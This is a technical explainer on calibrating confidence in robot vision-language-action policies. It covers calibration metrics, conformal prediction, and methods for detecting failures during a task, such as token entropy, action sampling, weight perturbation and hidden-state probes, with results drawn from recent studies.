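# Calibrated uncertainty for robots: making model confidence usable by planners and human operators

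## What a robot's confidence refers to, and when it is calibrated

A confidence estimate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a robot's software assigns to an action or prediction to indicate how likely it is to turn out right. Other software can use the number to choose between actions or stop the arm, and a person can use it to decide whether to step in. Confidence estimates are *calibrated* if they match how often those actions and predictions turn out right, so that a confidence of 0.8 is correct about 80% of the time. Weather forecasters have worked with this idea since the mid-20th century. It is new for the neural networks that now control many robot arms, and Zollo and Zemel (2025) present *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first study of its kind.

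A calibrated confidence value can still mislead a planner or operator who takes it to refer to a different kind of event from the one it was calibrated for.

### The parts of the system

The example here is a robot arm given the instruction "put the wine bottle on the rack". The task comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks used in much of this research. Zollo and Zemel chose it for closer study because a robot should be careful around glass.

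The arm is controlled by a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that maps camera images and the written instruction to motor commands. These commands set how far the gripper moves and turns, and whether it opens or closes. The model learns from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done successfully, often by a person steering the robot by remote control. Roboticists call any such controller a policy and one attempt from start to end a rollout.

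A *world model* is also a learned model, but it predicts observations instead of commands. Given the current images and a possible action, it predicts what the cameras will see next, for instance the bottle rising with the gripper or tipping over. A *planner* uses such predictions to choose an action. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, describe a simple one. It draws several candidate actions from the VLA, runs each of them one step forward, scores each result with an estimate of eventual success, and sends the action with the best score to the arm. (In their experiments a simulator does the work of the world model.)

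A *safety filter* may sit between the planner and the motors. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state, such as the bottle striking the edge of the rack. The *operator* is the person who supervises the robot and can take over. Many robots have only some of these parts.

Suppose the VLA assigns a probability of 0.9 to the command it has selected. All the evidence behind that number concerns the next motor command, but the planner uses it as the chance that the bottle will reach the rack. The safety filter allows faster motion because the number is high. The operator sees "90% confident" on the screen and takes it to mean that nothing will break.

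### Five events that a confidence can refer to

| Event | What settles whether it happened |
|---|---|
| The action matches the demonstrations | What a demonstrator would do in the same situation |
| The task will succeed | Whether the bottle is on the rack at the end |
| Harm will occur | Forces, breakage and displaced objects, during the attempt and after it |
| The scene is familiar | A comparison with the training data |
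| The policy has understood the instruction | Whether its behaviour changes correctly when the instruction or the scene changes |

Many VLAs give a probability for each part of a command, and the average of these probabilities is a common confidence estimate. A high average means the network concentrates its probability on one command. Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA* that this value is not a known probability of task success. If the arm knocks the bottle over and the bottle rolls out of reach, the network may still give a high probability to its next command, although the task can no longer succeed. Zollo and Zemel offer this as a reason such confidence gets less reliable late in a rollout.

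A model can also have low confidence when its choice has no bearing on success. For example, an empty gripper can open or close on its way to the bottle without affecting the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues imagine demonstrators who opened and closed it at random. A network well trained on those demonstrations will split its probability between the two actions, so its confidence in either will be low. In 100 simulated test configurations, Godwin found that the raw action probabilities of one widely used VLA ranked failures no better than chance. The ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, was 0.45, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

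Robots cause harm during successful attempts more often than one might expect. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 policies on LIBERO and checked every rollout for violations such as contact forces above 200 newtons and bystander objects pushed by 5 millimetres or more. On the group of tasks that includes the wine bottle, the policies succeeded in 94.7% of attempts on average, but only 68.3% of attempts were free of violations, so at least 26% of all attempts reached the goal with a violation along the way.

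The exact rate warrants some caution because the forces are simulated, the thresholds are stand-ins for real safety limits, and the typical force violation on LIBERO lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. When the team counted only forces lasting at least two steps, the share of unsafe rollouts among the fifteen most successful policies fell from 18–28% to 10–22%, which is still a lot. What counts as harm also depends on the task. For example, Fan and colleagues switch off their tilt limit for the wine rack because a bottle has to tilt to go in.

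Harm can also occur after the success check. A bottle on a shelf may satisfy the goal but stand too close to the edge, so *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs its simulation for five more seconds after each success. Each of its 97 tasks contains a hazard, and 71% of the successful rollouts were unsafe. The rate doesn't apply to ordinary kitchens, where not every task involves a hazard, but it shows how much unsafe behavior a success check can miss.

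A success estimate still carries some information about harm, but it cannot replace a separate estimate of harm. In the data of Fan and colleagues, 58% of failed rollouts broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) targets the probability that a rollout both succeeds and stays safe. This probability has to be measured directly, because 94.7% success and 68.3% safety are consistent with any value from 63.0% to 68.3%.

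Familiarity and competence are different, though easily confused. The arm may put the bottle on the rack without trouble even if a new label makes its images unfamiliar, while a wet bottle may slip even if it otherwise looks just like those in the demonstrations. *EqC* (2026) lists slipping contact, hidden objects and accumulating control errors as frequent causes of failure in familiar set-ups, and labels rollouts only by their outcome. *SAFE* (2025) notes that a general-purpose policy will meet tasks outside its training data, and that a detector should not count these as failures for that reason alone.

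Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence if someone checks what it predicts. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a measure of unfamiliar observations with a separate measure of uncertainty about the action. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) first scores how well successful demonstrations cover the current situation. This score measures only how unusual the situation is, so the method then uses rollouts with known outcomes, including failures, to convert it into a probability of success.

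The instruction is the hardest of the five to check, because a policy can succeed without using it. When Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave a VLA an empty instruction in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, its success rate fell from 99% to 96% on LIBERO's Object tasks and from 99% to 12% on the Goal tasks, ten of which share a single scene. The high success rate on the Object tasks is therefore little evidence that the policy uses the instruction there. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) also concludes that task success reflects instruction following only indirectly.

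In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked a policy to put a plate on a cabinet. It put a bowl there instead, with a clean grasp and a path much like those in its demonstrations. Across 381 probes with altered instructions or layouts, 69% of rollouts followed some familiar behaviour. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy made nearly the same movements when its instruction was replaced by a string of random letters. If an operator asks such a policy to put the wine bottle *beside* the rack, it may place the bottle neatly on the rack. The scene is familiar and the action matches a demonstration, so both of those confidences could well be high.

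### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Let C be the confidence and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Perfect calibration means

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every value c.

The definition does not specify what Y stands for. On the Goal tasks, a constant confidence of 0.947 would be calibrated if Y means that the attempt succeeds, but 26 percentage points too high if Y means that the attempt is safe.

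Calibration is also a property of a collection of attempts. Zollo and Zemel show two rollouts of the wine-bottle task in which confidence started below their warning threshold. The arm knocked the bottle down in one rollout and succeeded in the other. Neither result shows that the starting confidence was wrong.

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Attempts are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its success rate, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. The result depends on the amount of data, because success rates measured from few attempts are noisy. Zollo and Zemel divide 500 rollouts into 12 bins, or about 42 per bin. If the true success rate in a bin is 70%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 6 or 7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated robot would therefore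 have an ECE of about 0.06 in such a test, unless the estimator corrects for this sampling error.

The *Brier score* avoids bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y the outcome, and lower is better. Take all the attempts with confidence c, and let s be the fraction of them that succeed. Their average score is

s(1 − c)² + (1 − s)c² = (c − s)² + s(1 − s).

The term (c − s)² is the calibration error. The term s(1 − s) is small if nearly all the attempts in the group succeed or nearly all fail, so it measures how well the confidence separates attempts with different outcomes, which is called discrimination.

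A robot that outputs 0.7 before every attempt and succeeds in 70% of them is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, all of which comes from the discrimination term. Its confidence is useless for deciding when to stop, because any threshold below 0.7 lets every attempt run and any threshold above 0.7 stops them all.

Compare a robot with the same overall success rate that outputs 0.95 for half of its attempts and 0.45 for the other half, and is right about both rates. Stopping at 0.45 would halt 100 of 200 attempts, 55 of which would have failed. Only 5 of the 100 that continue fail. Suppose finally that a software change lowers all these outputs by 0.4:

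| Confidence output | ECE | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 or 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.1475 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 or 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.1475 | 0.3075 | 0.80 |

The shifted output has the worst Brier score of the three, but it separates the attempts as well as before, and adding 0.4 corrects it. Correcting the constant output would require new information about the individual attempts.

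Comparing methods by ECE alone can favor one that cannot distinguish failures from successes. Huang and colleagues tested a constant predictor, which gives the same confidence every time, on a policy that succeeds about nine times in ten. The constant predictor had the lowest ECE of all the methods, 0.017 against 0.062 for their own, but its ROC-AUC for failures was 0.500, which is chance level, against 0.876 for theirs.

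### Chance and missing knowledge

A robot can have a confidence of 0.7 in grasping a bottle for two different reasons. The bottle may slip by chance in three of ten attempts that start the same way, because friction and motor noise vary slightly. Or the training data may never have covered bottles of that shape, so the model has no good basis for a prediction. This second kind of uncertainty is called *epistemic*. It comes from limited data or imperfect learning, and more data can reduce it.

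A common way to tell them apart is to train several models for the same job and compare their predictions. Suppose five models all predict success with probability 0.7. The outcome has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and since the models agree, all of it counts as chance. Now suppose they predict 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The average and variance are the same, but only 0.05 of the variance is chance, and the other 0.16 is disagreement between the models. A firmer grip might help in the first case, but in the second it makes more sense to collect demonstrations with this bottle or ask the operator.

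The method can miss a gap in the training data that all five models share, because they may all predict 1 and all be wrong. What counts as chance also depends on the sensors. How full the bottle is looks like chance to a model that has only cameras, but a force sensor in the wrist would reveal it.

### Conformal prediction with nineteen attempts

*Conformal prediction* takes an error rate that the user can tolerate and produces a threshold that keeps errors within it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method assumes nothing about the model and little about the data, so it suits neural networks well. The simplest version, *split* conformal prediction, sets some data aside for calibration. Suppose a world model predicts where the bottle will stand after the arm lets go, and the planner can tolerate a wrong prediction in 10% of cases.

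1. Train the world model, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a score that grows as a prediction gets worse. Here it is the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the bottle.
3. Run 19 attempts that played no part in the training, and sort their scores. Say they are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16, 18, 20, 23, 31 and 58 millimetres.
4. Compute (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. The threshold is the 18th smallest score, 31 millimetres.
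5. On the next attempt, draw a circle with a radius of 31 millimetres around the predicted position. The planner keeps the whole circle clear.

The new attempt brings the number of scores to 20. If it is the same kind of attempt as the others, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20. The attempt falls outside the circle only if its score ranks 19 or 20, which has a probability of 2 in 20. By the same arithmetic, a 10% error budget needs at least 9 calibration attempts and a 1% budget needs at least 99, because with fewer the required rank does not exist.

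The precise version of "no different in kind" is *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. A moved camera, a new type of bottle or an update to the policy can each break exchangeability. Counting successive video frames as separate cases can also break it, because frames from one rollout resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from the next. For this reason, 19 frames from a single rollout are no substitute for 19 rollouts. Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold as errors come in, is one way to handle changing conditions.

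The guarantee depends on which cases supply the scores. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use only successful rollouts to set the threshold for stopping the robot. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with these, it will finish without a false alarm with the chosen probability. This does not guarantee that the alarm will catch any particular share of failures.

The 90% is also an average over both the calibration sets one might have collected and the cases themselves. With only 19 attempts, about one calibration set in twelve yields a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of later cases. Coverage can also differ between kinds of case. If the circle contains 97.5% of the dark bottles and 60% of the transparent ones, and one bottle in five is transparent, overall coverage is exactly 90%. No choice of score removes this limit altogether. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and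 Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts the proof that a guarantee for each individual case is impossible if the data may follow any continuous distribution. An engineer who knows about the transparent bottles can calibrate for them separately, which takes at least nine attempts with each kind if 10% of cases may be missed.

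## Getting a confidence signal out of a vision-language-action model

Conformal prediction sets a threshold on a score that the engineer has to supply. If they have only the VLA's outputs, they can use the probabilities of its commands or compare several commands. With access to the weights, they can also run altered copies of the model or train a small detector on its hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between the layers of the network. All of these scores rank attempts by risk, but they aren't probabilities of success until someone has checked them against outcomes.

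### Probabilities of action tokens

OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that appears in many of these experiments, produces each command as seven tokens: three for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each token the network spreads probability over 256 possible values. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

which is 0 if one value has all the probability and about 5.5 if all 256 are equally likely. The model computes these probabilities anyway to choose its command, so the score is almost free.

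The simplest confidence signals from a vision-language-action model can do no better than chance. *SAFE* tested four versions on OpenVLA and found ROC-AUCs between 0.44 and 0.53 on familiar tasks (0.5 is chance). Godwin also found chance-level performance with a similar score.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, attribute the problem to averaging entropy over the whole rollout. Suppose entropy is 1 throughout a 400-step rollout, except for 20 steps around a bad grasp, where it is 3. The average is 1.1, but a successful rollout with a little harmless hesitation could have the same average. The highest average over any 50 consecutive steps is 1.8, which stands out more.

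Their score is therefore the highest average entropy over any window of a fixed length. It also weights each token's entropy by whether that part of the command has just changed sign, a symptom of a shaking arm, and gives each of the command's seven parts its own weight. An automated search picks the settings that best separate failures from successes in half of the rollouts, and the other half serves as the test. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, the plain average had a ROC-AUC of 0.468. The window raised this to 0.699, the sign-change weighting to 0.738, and the search to 0.838.

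The search gave the gripper the maximum weight on all four sets of tasks, which makes sense if many failures begin with a missed grasp. The case for weighting sign changes is weaker, because the search put nearly all the weight on steps where the command changed sign on two sets and did the opposite on the other two. Settings tuned on LIBERO-Spatial alone still reached 0.715 on LIBERO-10, so the method carries over to new tasks to some degree. Part of the gain may come from rollout length, though. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as it succeeds, so failed rollouts last longer and have more windows from which to take a maximum.

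### Why flow-based models have no token probabilities

Many recent VLAs, such as π0.5 and SmolVLA, use *flow matching* instead of action tokens. Flow matching starts from random numbers and turns them into commands in about ten small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which each number should change. SmolVLA produces a *chunk* of 50 commands this way, with seven numbers per command, or 350 numbers in total. It never lists the alternatives with a probability for each.

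It is possible to recover a probability density from the velocities. If x₀ is the random start and x₁ the finished chunk, then

log p(x₁) = log p(x₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(xₛ, s) ds.

The divergence ∇·v measures how fast neighbouring points move apart, which lowers the probability density around them. Calculating it exactly requires a derivative for each of the 350 numbers at every step. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, rule this out because it takes too much computation. The density would also share the main weakness of token probabilities, because it only measures how concentrated the policy's choices are.

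### Spread among sampled actions

A simpler option is to run the model several times with different random numbers and measure how much the resulting commands vary. In *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one slowed the flow-based model π0 by a factor of 1.5 and the related token-based model π0-FAST by a factor of 2.2. The total variance of the samples had an average ROC-AUC of 0.71 on simulated tasks not used for tuning.

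High variance among sampled actions can be harmless. Suppose a policy can grasp a cup by the handle, 4 centimetres to the left of its centre, or by the rim, 4 centimetres to the right. If half of the samples go to each side, their variance is 16 square centimetres, even though all of them would succeed. Variance can also be zero when every sample fails, as happens if they all go to the same empty spot beside the cup.

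*LM-X* (2026) points out that diverse samples from flow-based models can reflect either several valid behaviours or unpredictable control, and that diversity alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. *LM-X* trains the network to output a variance with each velocity, but that variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty either.

The empty-spot problem may explain a result in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026), which tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes. When the objects in the Object tasks were moved, the policy succeeded in 21% of attempts, and the variance of five samples ranked its failures slightly worse than chance, at 0.484.

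### Consistency between successive chunks

Most policies that produce chunks of commands execute only the first part of each chunk before they plan again. If a chunk has 16 commands and the robot executes 8, the last 8 of the old plan and the first 8 of the new plan cover the same time steps. A large difference between them means the policy has changed its plan.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares the gripper positions in the policy's new plan with those in its previous one. It averages the differences and divides by how far the new plan moves the gripper, since a one-centimetre mismatch matters more in a slow, precise motion. Policies sometimes replan for good reasons, so the score is a running average in which each new value counts for only 10%. The method needs one sample per step and no extra run of the network.

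A policy that repeats the same failed grasp over and over is perfectly consistent, however. *VLA-FAIL* therefore adds a second score, which measures how unusual the hidden state is. For each position in the chunk it takes the feature vector f from the last layer and compares it with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the same features on the fine-tuning data:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

This is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. In a flow-based model the features also depend on the random start, so the method always uses the same start when computing the distance. The largest distance in the chunk is the score, and the alarm goes off if either score crosses its threshold. Neither score requires examples of failure. Computing both raised the time per chunk from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139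 milliseconds for X-VLA, another flow-based model. Preparation took about an hour.

Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of failures that the detector catches. A detector that guesses at random would score about the share of rollouts that fail. Across six real-robot tasks and two policies, the combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00. On LIBERO-Plus, another altered version of LIBERO, it averaged 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π0.5.

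Results depend heavily on the policy. An older, slower method that compares 32 samples from each plan scored 1.00 with X-VLA but 0.45 with π0.5. Combining the consistency and distance scores can also make results worse. In a real kitchen task with π0.5, consistency alone scored 0.99, while the combination scored only 0.74 because the distance score was poor. In *SAFE*'s real-robot test, a simpler consistency score from one sample did worse than chance on unseen tasks, with a ROC-AUC of 0.38.

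Seligmann and colleagues say their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or one that ignores its instruction. Both scores would probably have been low for the policy that put a bowl on the cabinet instead of a plate, because its motion was familiar. Consistency scores also require overlapping plans, so they don't apply to OpenVLA, which outputs one command at a time, or to any robot that executes each chunk to the end.

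### Disagreement between fine-tuned copies

The cup problem has a neat solution if one can train a second copy of the policy. Instead of comparing the finished commands, Römer and colleagues compare the velocities of the two copies at the same points along the way:

1. Draw random starting numbers and let copy A turn them into a chunk.
2. At each step on the way, compute the velocities of A and B at the same point and square the difference.
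3. Multiply by s/(1 − s), where s is the progress from 0 to 1, and average over the steps.
4. Do the same along the path of copy B, and average the two results.

If both copies have learned to grasp the cup by the handle and by the rim in the same proportions, their velocities agree at every point, so the score stays low even though some samples go to the handle and others to the rim. If the copies have learned different behavior where training data is missing, their velocities differ and the score rises.

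The weight in step 3 comes from a theorem. For exact velocity fields u¹ and u² under a common form of flow matching, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

D(p¹ ‖ p²) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u¹(xₛ, s) − u²(xₛ, s)‖² ds,

where the expectation is over points on the paths of the first field. A difference in velocity counts 9 times at s = 0.9 but only 0.11 times at s = 0.1, when most of the path is still ahead. With trained networks the identity is only an approximation.

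Training a VLA twice from scratch would cost too much, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pre-trained model twice, with the data in a different order each time. They use 10 to 20 successful rollouts per task to set thresholds, and measure *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Their method reached 72% across two simulated benchmarks and a real robot, compared with 64% for the best alternative. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms. It raised none in 81% of successful rollouts, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that look for unfamiliar observations.

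The added computing time depends on how many copies are compared and how thoroughly. On the real robot, the standard version added 89 milliseconds per chunk and had a balanced accuracy of 73%. A single comparison along a single path added 32 milliseconds and reached 70%, while four copies reached 78% but made the policy 2.5 times slower. Shared errors are a particular concern because the copies start from the same pre-trained weights and are trained on the same data.

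Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, ask whether the second copy is necessary. They save the hidden states z₁, …, z_N that the policy produces on its training demonstrations and measure how well these cover a new state z:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z).

Here k is a similarity that falls from 1 to 0 with distance, k(z, Z) lists the similarities between z and the saved states, K contains the similarities among the saved states, and λ is a small constant. The score is close to 0 near a demonstration and close to 1 far from all of them. With SmolVLA on LIBERO-10, it performed about as well as scores from two copies, and the version that uses the vision-language layers was up to 50 times faster to compute. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's own position can indicate which input is unfamiliar,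 but they don't measure how well the model can do the task.

### Perturbing the weights

Lee and Har replace the second copy with random changes to the first. To a weight matrix W with d inputs they add

ΔW = (σ/√d) A Bᵀ,

where A and B contain random numbers and have only 64 columns each, so that the changes take little memory. They run the original and four altered versions from the same random start and use the variance of the resulting commands as the score. Each altered version keeps its changes for the whole rollout, and the robot executes only the original's commands. The idea is that if the training data determine the right action firmly, small changes to the weights should barely affect it.

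Over 6,000 rollouts on LIBERO-PRO, perturbing the weights gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for the variance of five samples from the unaltered model, and scored higher on all twelve sets of tasks. It did not clearly beat the entropy of the gripper positions in those same samples, which averaged 0.843 and scored higher on six of the twelve sets. Sampled actions evidently carry more information about failure than the cup example suggests.

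The method needs no training, but it does need a good value of σ, which Lee and Har chose using failures. In simulation, they chose 0.6 for π0.5. On a real arm that puts a cup in a box, they tested five values on 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts and chose 0.1. The ROC-AUC had already fallen to 0.40 at 0.3, so 0.6 would have been useless there.

In the final test, they replaced the familiar green cup with a black one. The score reached 0.862, and a novelty detector reached 0.948. But the same kind of detector ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 on LIBERO-PRO, so its success with one cup and one task is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

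### Probes trained on hidden states

The signals described so far depend on a guess about what failure will look like. A *probe* is a small network that learns this from examples instead. *SAFE* is the standard design and the baseline for most later probes.

At every step, *SAFE* takes the vectors from the last layer of the VLA, just before they become tokens or velocities, and combines them into one vector, for example by averaging. The simpler of its two probes has two layers and turns this vector into a number between 0 and 1. This probe's failure score is the sum of these numbers so far. The other probe is an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. Both take less than a minute to train and less than a millisecond to run.

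The training labels are crude because every step in a failed rollout counts as a failure, including those before anything went wrong. Engineers don't have to mark the moment of failure, but they still need many failed rollouts. For the real robot, *SAFE* used 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts on each of 13 tasks.

LIBERO stops successful rollouts early, so a detector could separate them perfectly from the failures just by counting steps. *SAFE* avoids this by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. The results below are ROC-AUCs for the simpler probe, with some tasks held out of training entirely.

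| Policy and tasks | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Best other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| π0, SimplerEnv (another simulator) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In simulation, the probe averages 0.78 on unseen tasks, while the best single alternative, a distance between hidden states, averages 0.74. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, which arises because the result depends heavily on which tasks are held out.

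Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the labels in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They suspected that steps after a failure teach a probe what a failed attempt looks like, which does little to help prevent one. They therefore marked the moment of failure in a collection of 3,180 rollouts and trained only on the steps before it. On unseen tasks, this increased the area under their early-detection curve by up to 30% over the strongest learned alternative. Their probe also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress.

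Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested how simple a probe can be. Covering part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle lowered its success rate from 57% to 17% on five LIBERO-10 tasks. They then used a linear probe on one middle layer to identify the last 15 steps before each failure. Within failed rollouts, the probe reached a ROC-AUC of 0.972, while disagreement between actions under small changes to the image was close to chance, at 0.496.

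That 0.972 is much less impressive than it looks, because the training and test rollouts had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe was tested on near-copies of its training data. When the camera image shifted instead, its ROC-AUC was 0.689. With an unobstructed camera and a threshold that only 5% of steps exceeded, it still gave 3.32 separate warnings per rollout. Some of these may have been justified, since the policy often fails with a clear view too, but an operator would soon start ignoring them.

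### What a probe's score depends on

A probe could respond to some general sign that an attempt is going wrong, or it could identify which task the robot is doing and output how often that task fails. Hidden states contain enough information for the latter. Grant and colleagues could identify the task from them with 97.7% to 100% accuracy in two VLAs.

A confidence score can reach a respectable ROC-AUC just by recognizing the task. Tang and colleagues list OpenVLA's success rate on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, from 22% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting cream cheese and butter in a basket. A score equal to each task's failure rate would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.69 on those 500 rollouts, though this is slightly inflated because the failure rates come from the same rollouts. By comparison, *SAFE*'s probe scored only 0.73 with OpenVLA on the tasks used to train the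 probe.

Other results also suggest that the task matters. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the probe flagged 40% of the failures after the first step, when the arm had hardly had time to make a mistake. Those alarms must come from the task or the starting scene. They are good forecasts, and a planner could use them to decline the job, but an operator can't use them to tell that this particular attempt has gone wrong. Keller and colleagues found something similar for scores that use no failure labels. Such a score does well on the usual LIBERO-10 tests mainly by separating well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. Chance affects individual attempts so much that the tests provide little evidence about rankings within a task.

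Holding out tasks is a better test, though not a complete one. A probe can't have memorized a new task's failure rate, but if several new tasks go into one ROC-AUC, it can still score higher by recognizing which of them look difficult. The SimplerEnv result is the most informative because *SAFE* held out only one task per robot there, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise the score. The probe still reached 0.85. This is good evidence that different tasks share a sign of failure. It is weaker evidence for early warning, because SimplerEnv rollouts continue for the full time even after a success, and the score may partly reflect a task that is visibly finished.

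How well a failure signal in the hidden states generalizes across tasks seems to depend on how similar the failures are. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, the arm usually becomes unstable and moves out of view, and *SAFE* found that the hidden states of failed rollouts from different tasks were close together. On the real robot, the failures were more varied, the hidden states showed no clear separation, and ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. Results for a robot with many different jobs will probably be closer to those on the real robot than to those on LIBERO.

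Software agents raise the same problem, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a test that would transfer well to robots. It trains linear probes on a language model's hidden states and tests them on tasks held out of training. It computes the ROC-AUC within each task, so the score reflects only differences between attempts at the same task. It also compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the attempt so far, and repeats the training with shuffled labels to check that the score falls to chance. Passing all of these checks would be much stronger evidence that a robot probe detects failure.

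Even then, the threshold may not carry over to unseen tasks. When Podolinsky and colleagues tested on such tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit they had set in 40% to 86% of runs with their method, and in 0% to 21% of runs with the detectors they compared it against.

For a flow-based policy that replans before each chunk ends, the two *VLA-FAIL* scores are a sensible starting point because they need no examples of failure and hardly slow the robot down. A probe is worth adding once there are enough labelled failures from tasks similar to the robot's own. The table gives averages over each study's test sets where available. The last column can't be used to rank the methods because the policies, tasks and metrics differ.

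| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost at run time | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, with window and weights | Output probabilities, and labelled rollouts for tuning | Negligible | ROC-AUC 0.84 on four LIBERO sets (Tang and colleagues) |
| Spread among sampled actions | Repeated sampling | 1.5 to 2.2 times the run time for ten samples | ROC-AUC 0.843 on LIBERO-PRO, for position entropy (Lee and Har) |
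| Chunk consistency and feature distance | Overlapping chunks, last-layer features and fine-tuning data | 1% to 2% | Precision-recall area 0.94 with X-VLA and 0.72 with π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus (Seligmann and colleagues) |
| Velocity disagreement | A second fine-tuned copy | 19% to 53% | Balanced accuracy 72% in simulation and on a real robot (Römer and colleagues) |
| Coverage by training data | Hidden states and demonstrations | Up to 50 times less than scoring with two copies | About equal to two copies on LIBERO-10 (Keller and colleagues) |
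| Perturbed weights | Weights, and some failures to set the strength | Four more runs of the model | ROC-AUC 0.866 on LIBERO-PRO (Lee and Har) |
| Probe on hidden states | Hidden states, and labelled successes and failures | Under 1 millisecond per step | ROC-AUC 0.78 on unseen simulated tasks and 0.64 on unseen real ones (*SAFE*) |

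## Turning the signal into a probability that holds during the task

An engineer turns failure scores into probabilities by comparing the scores with outcomes. The probabilities have to be calibrated at every step of the task, because a planner may use one before the arm moves, while the gripper closes on a bottle, or after the bottle has fallen.

### Token probabilities before the first movement

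Zollo and Zemel tested whether the probabilities of action tokens can already serve as a chance of success. They ran four VLAs that output tokens (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four LIBERO task sets (Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10). They also ran OpenVLA on the first three sets with its weights compressed to 8 and 4 bits. Each of the resulting 22 combinations of model and task set had 500 rollouts, covering ten tasks with 50 starting positions each.

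Their confidence is the average probability of the selected tokens. For OpenVLA's seven tokens, this is

c = (1/7) Σ_d max_k p_d(k),

where p_d(k) is the probability of value k for part d of the command. Most of their results use the confidence at the first step, because a warning is worth most before the arm has touched anything.

The table shows six of the 22 combinations. The last column is the Brier score, s(1 − s), from always predicting the success rate s.

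| Model and tasks | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

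OpenVLA is overconfident on LIBERO-10. It fails in nearly half of its attempts, but its ECE of 0.381 implies that its confidence averages roughly 0.9. UniVLA is mostly underconfident on the Spatial tasks, where it succeeds so often that overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its 0.162 ECE.

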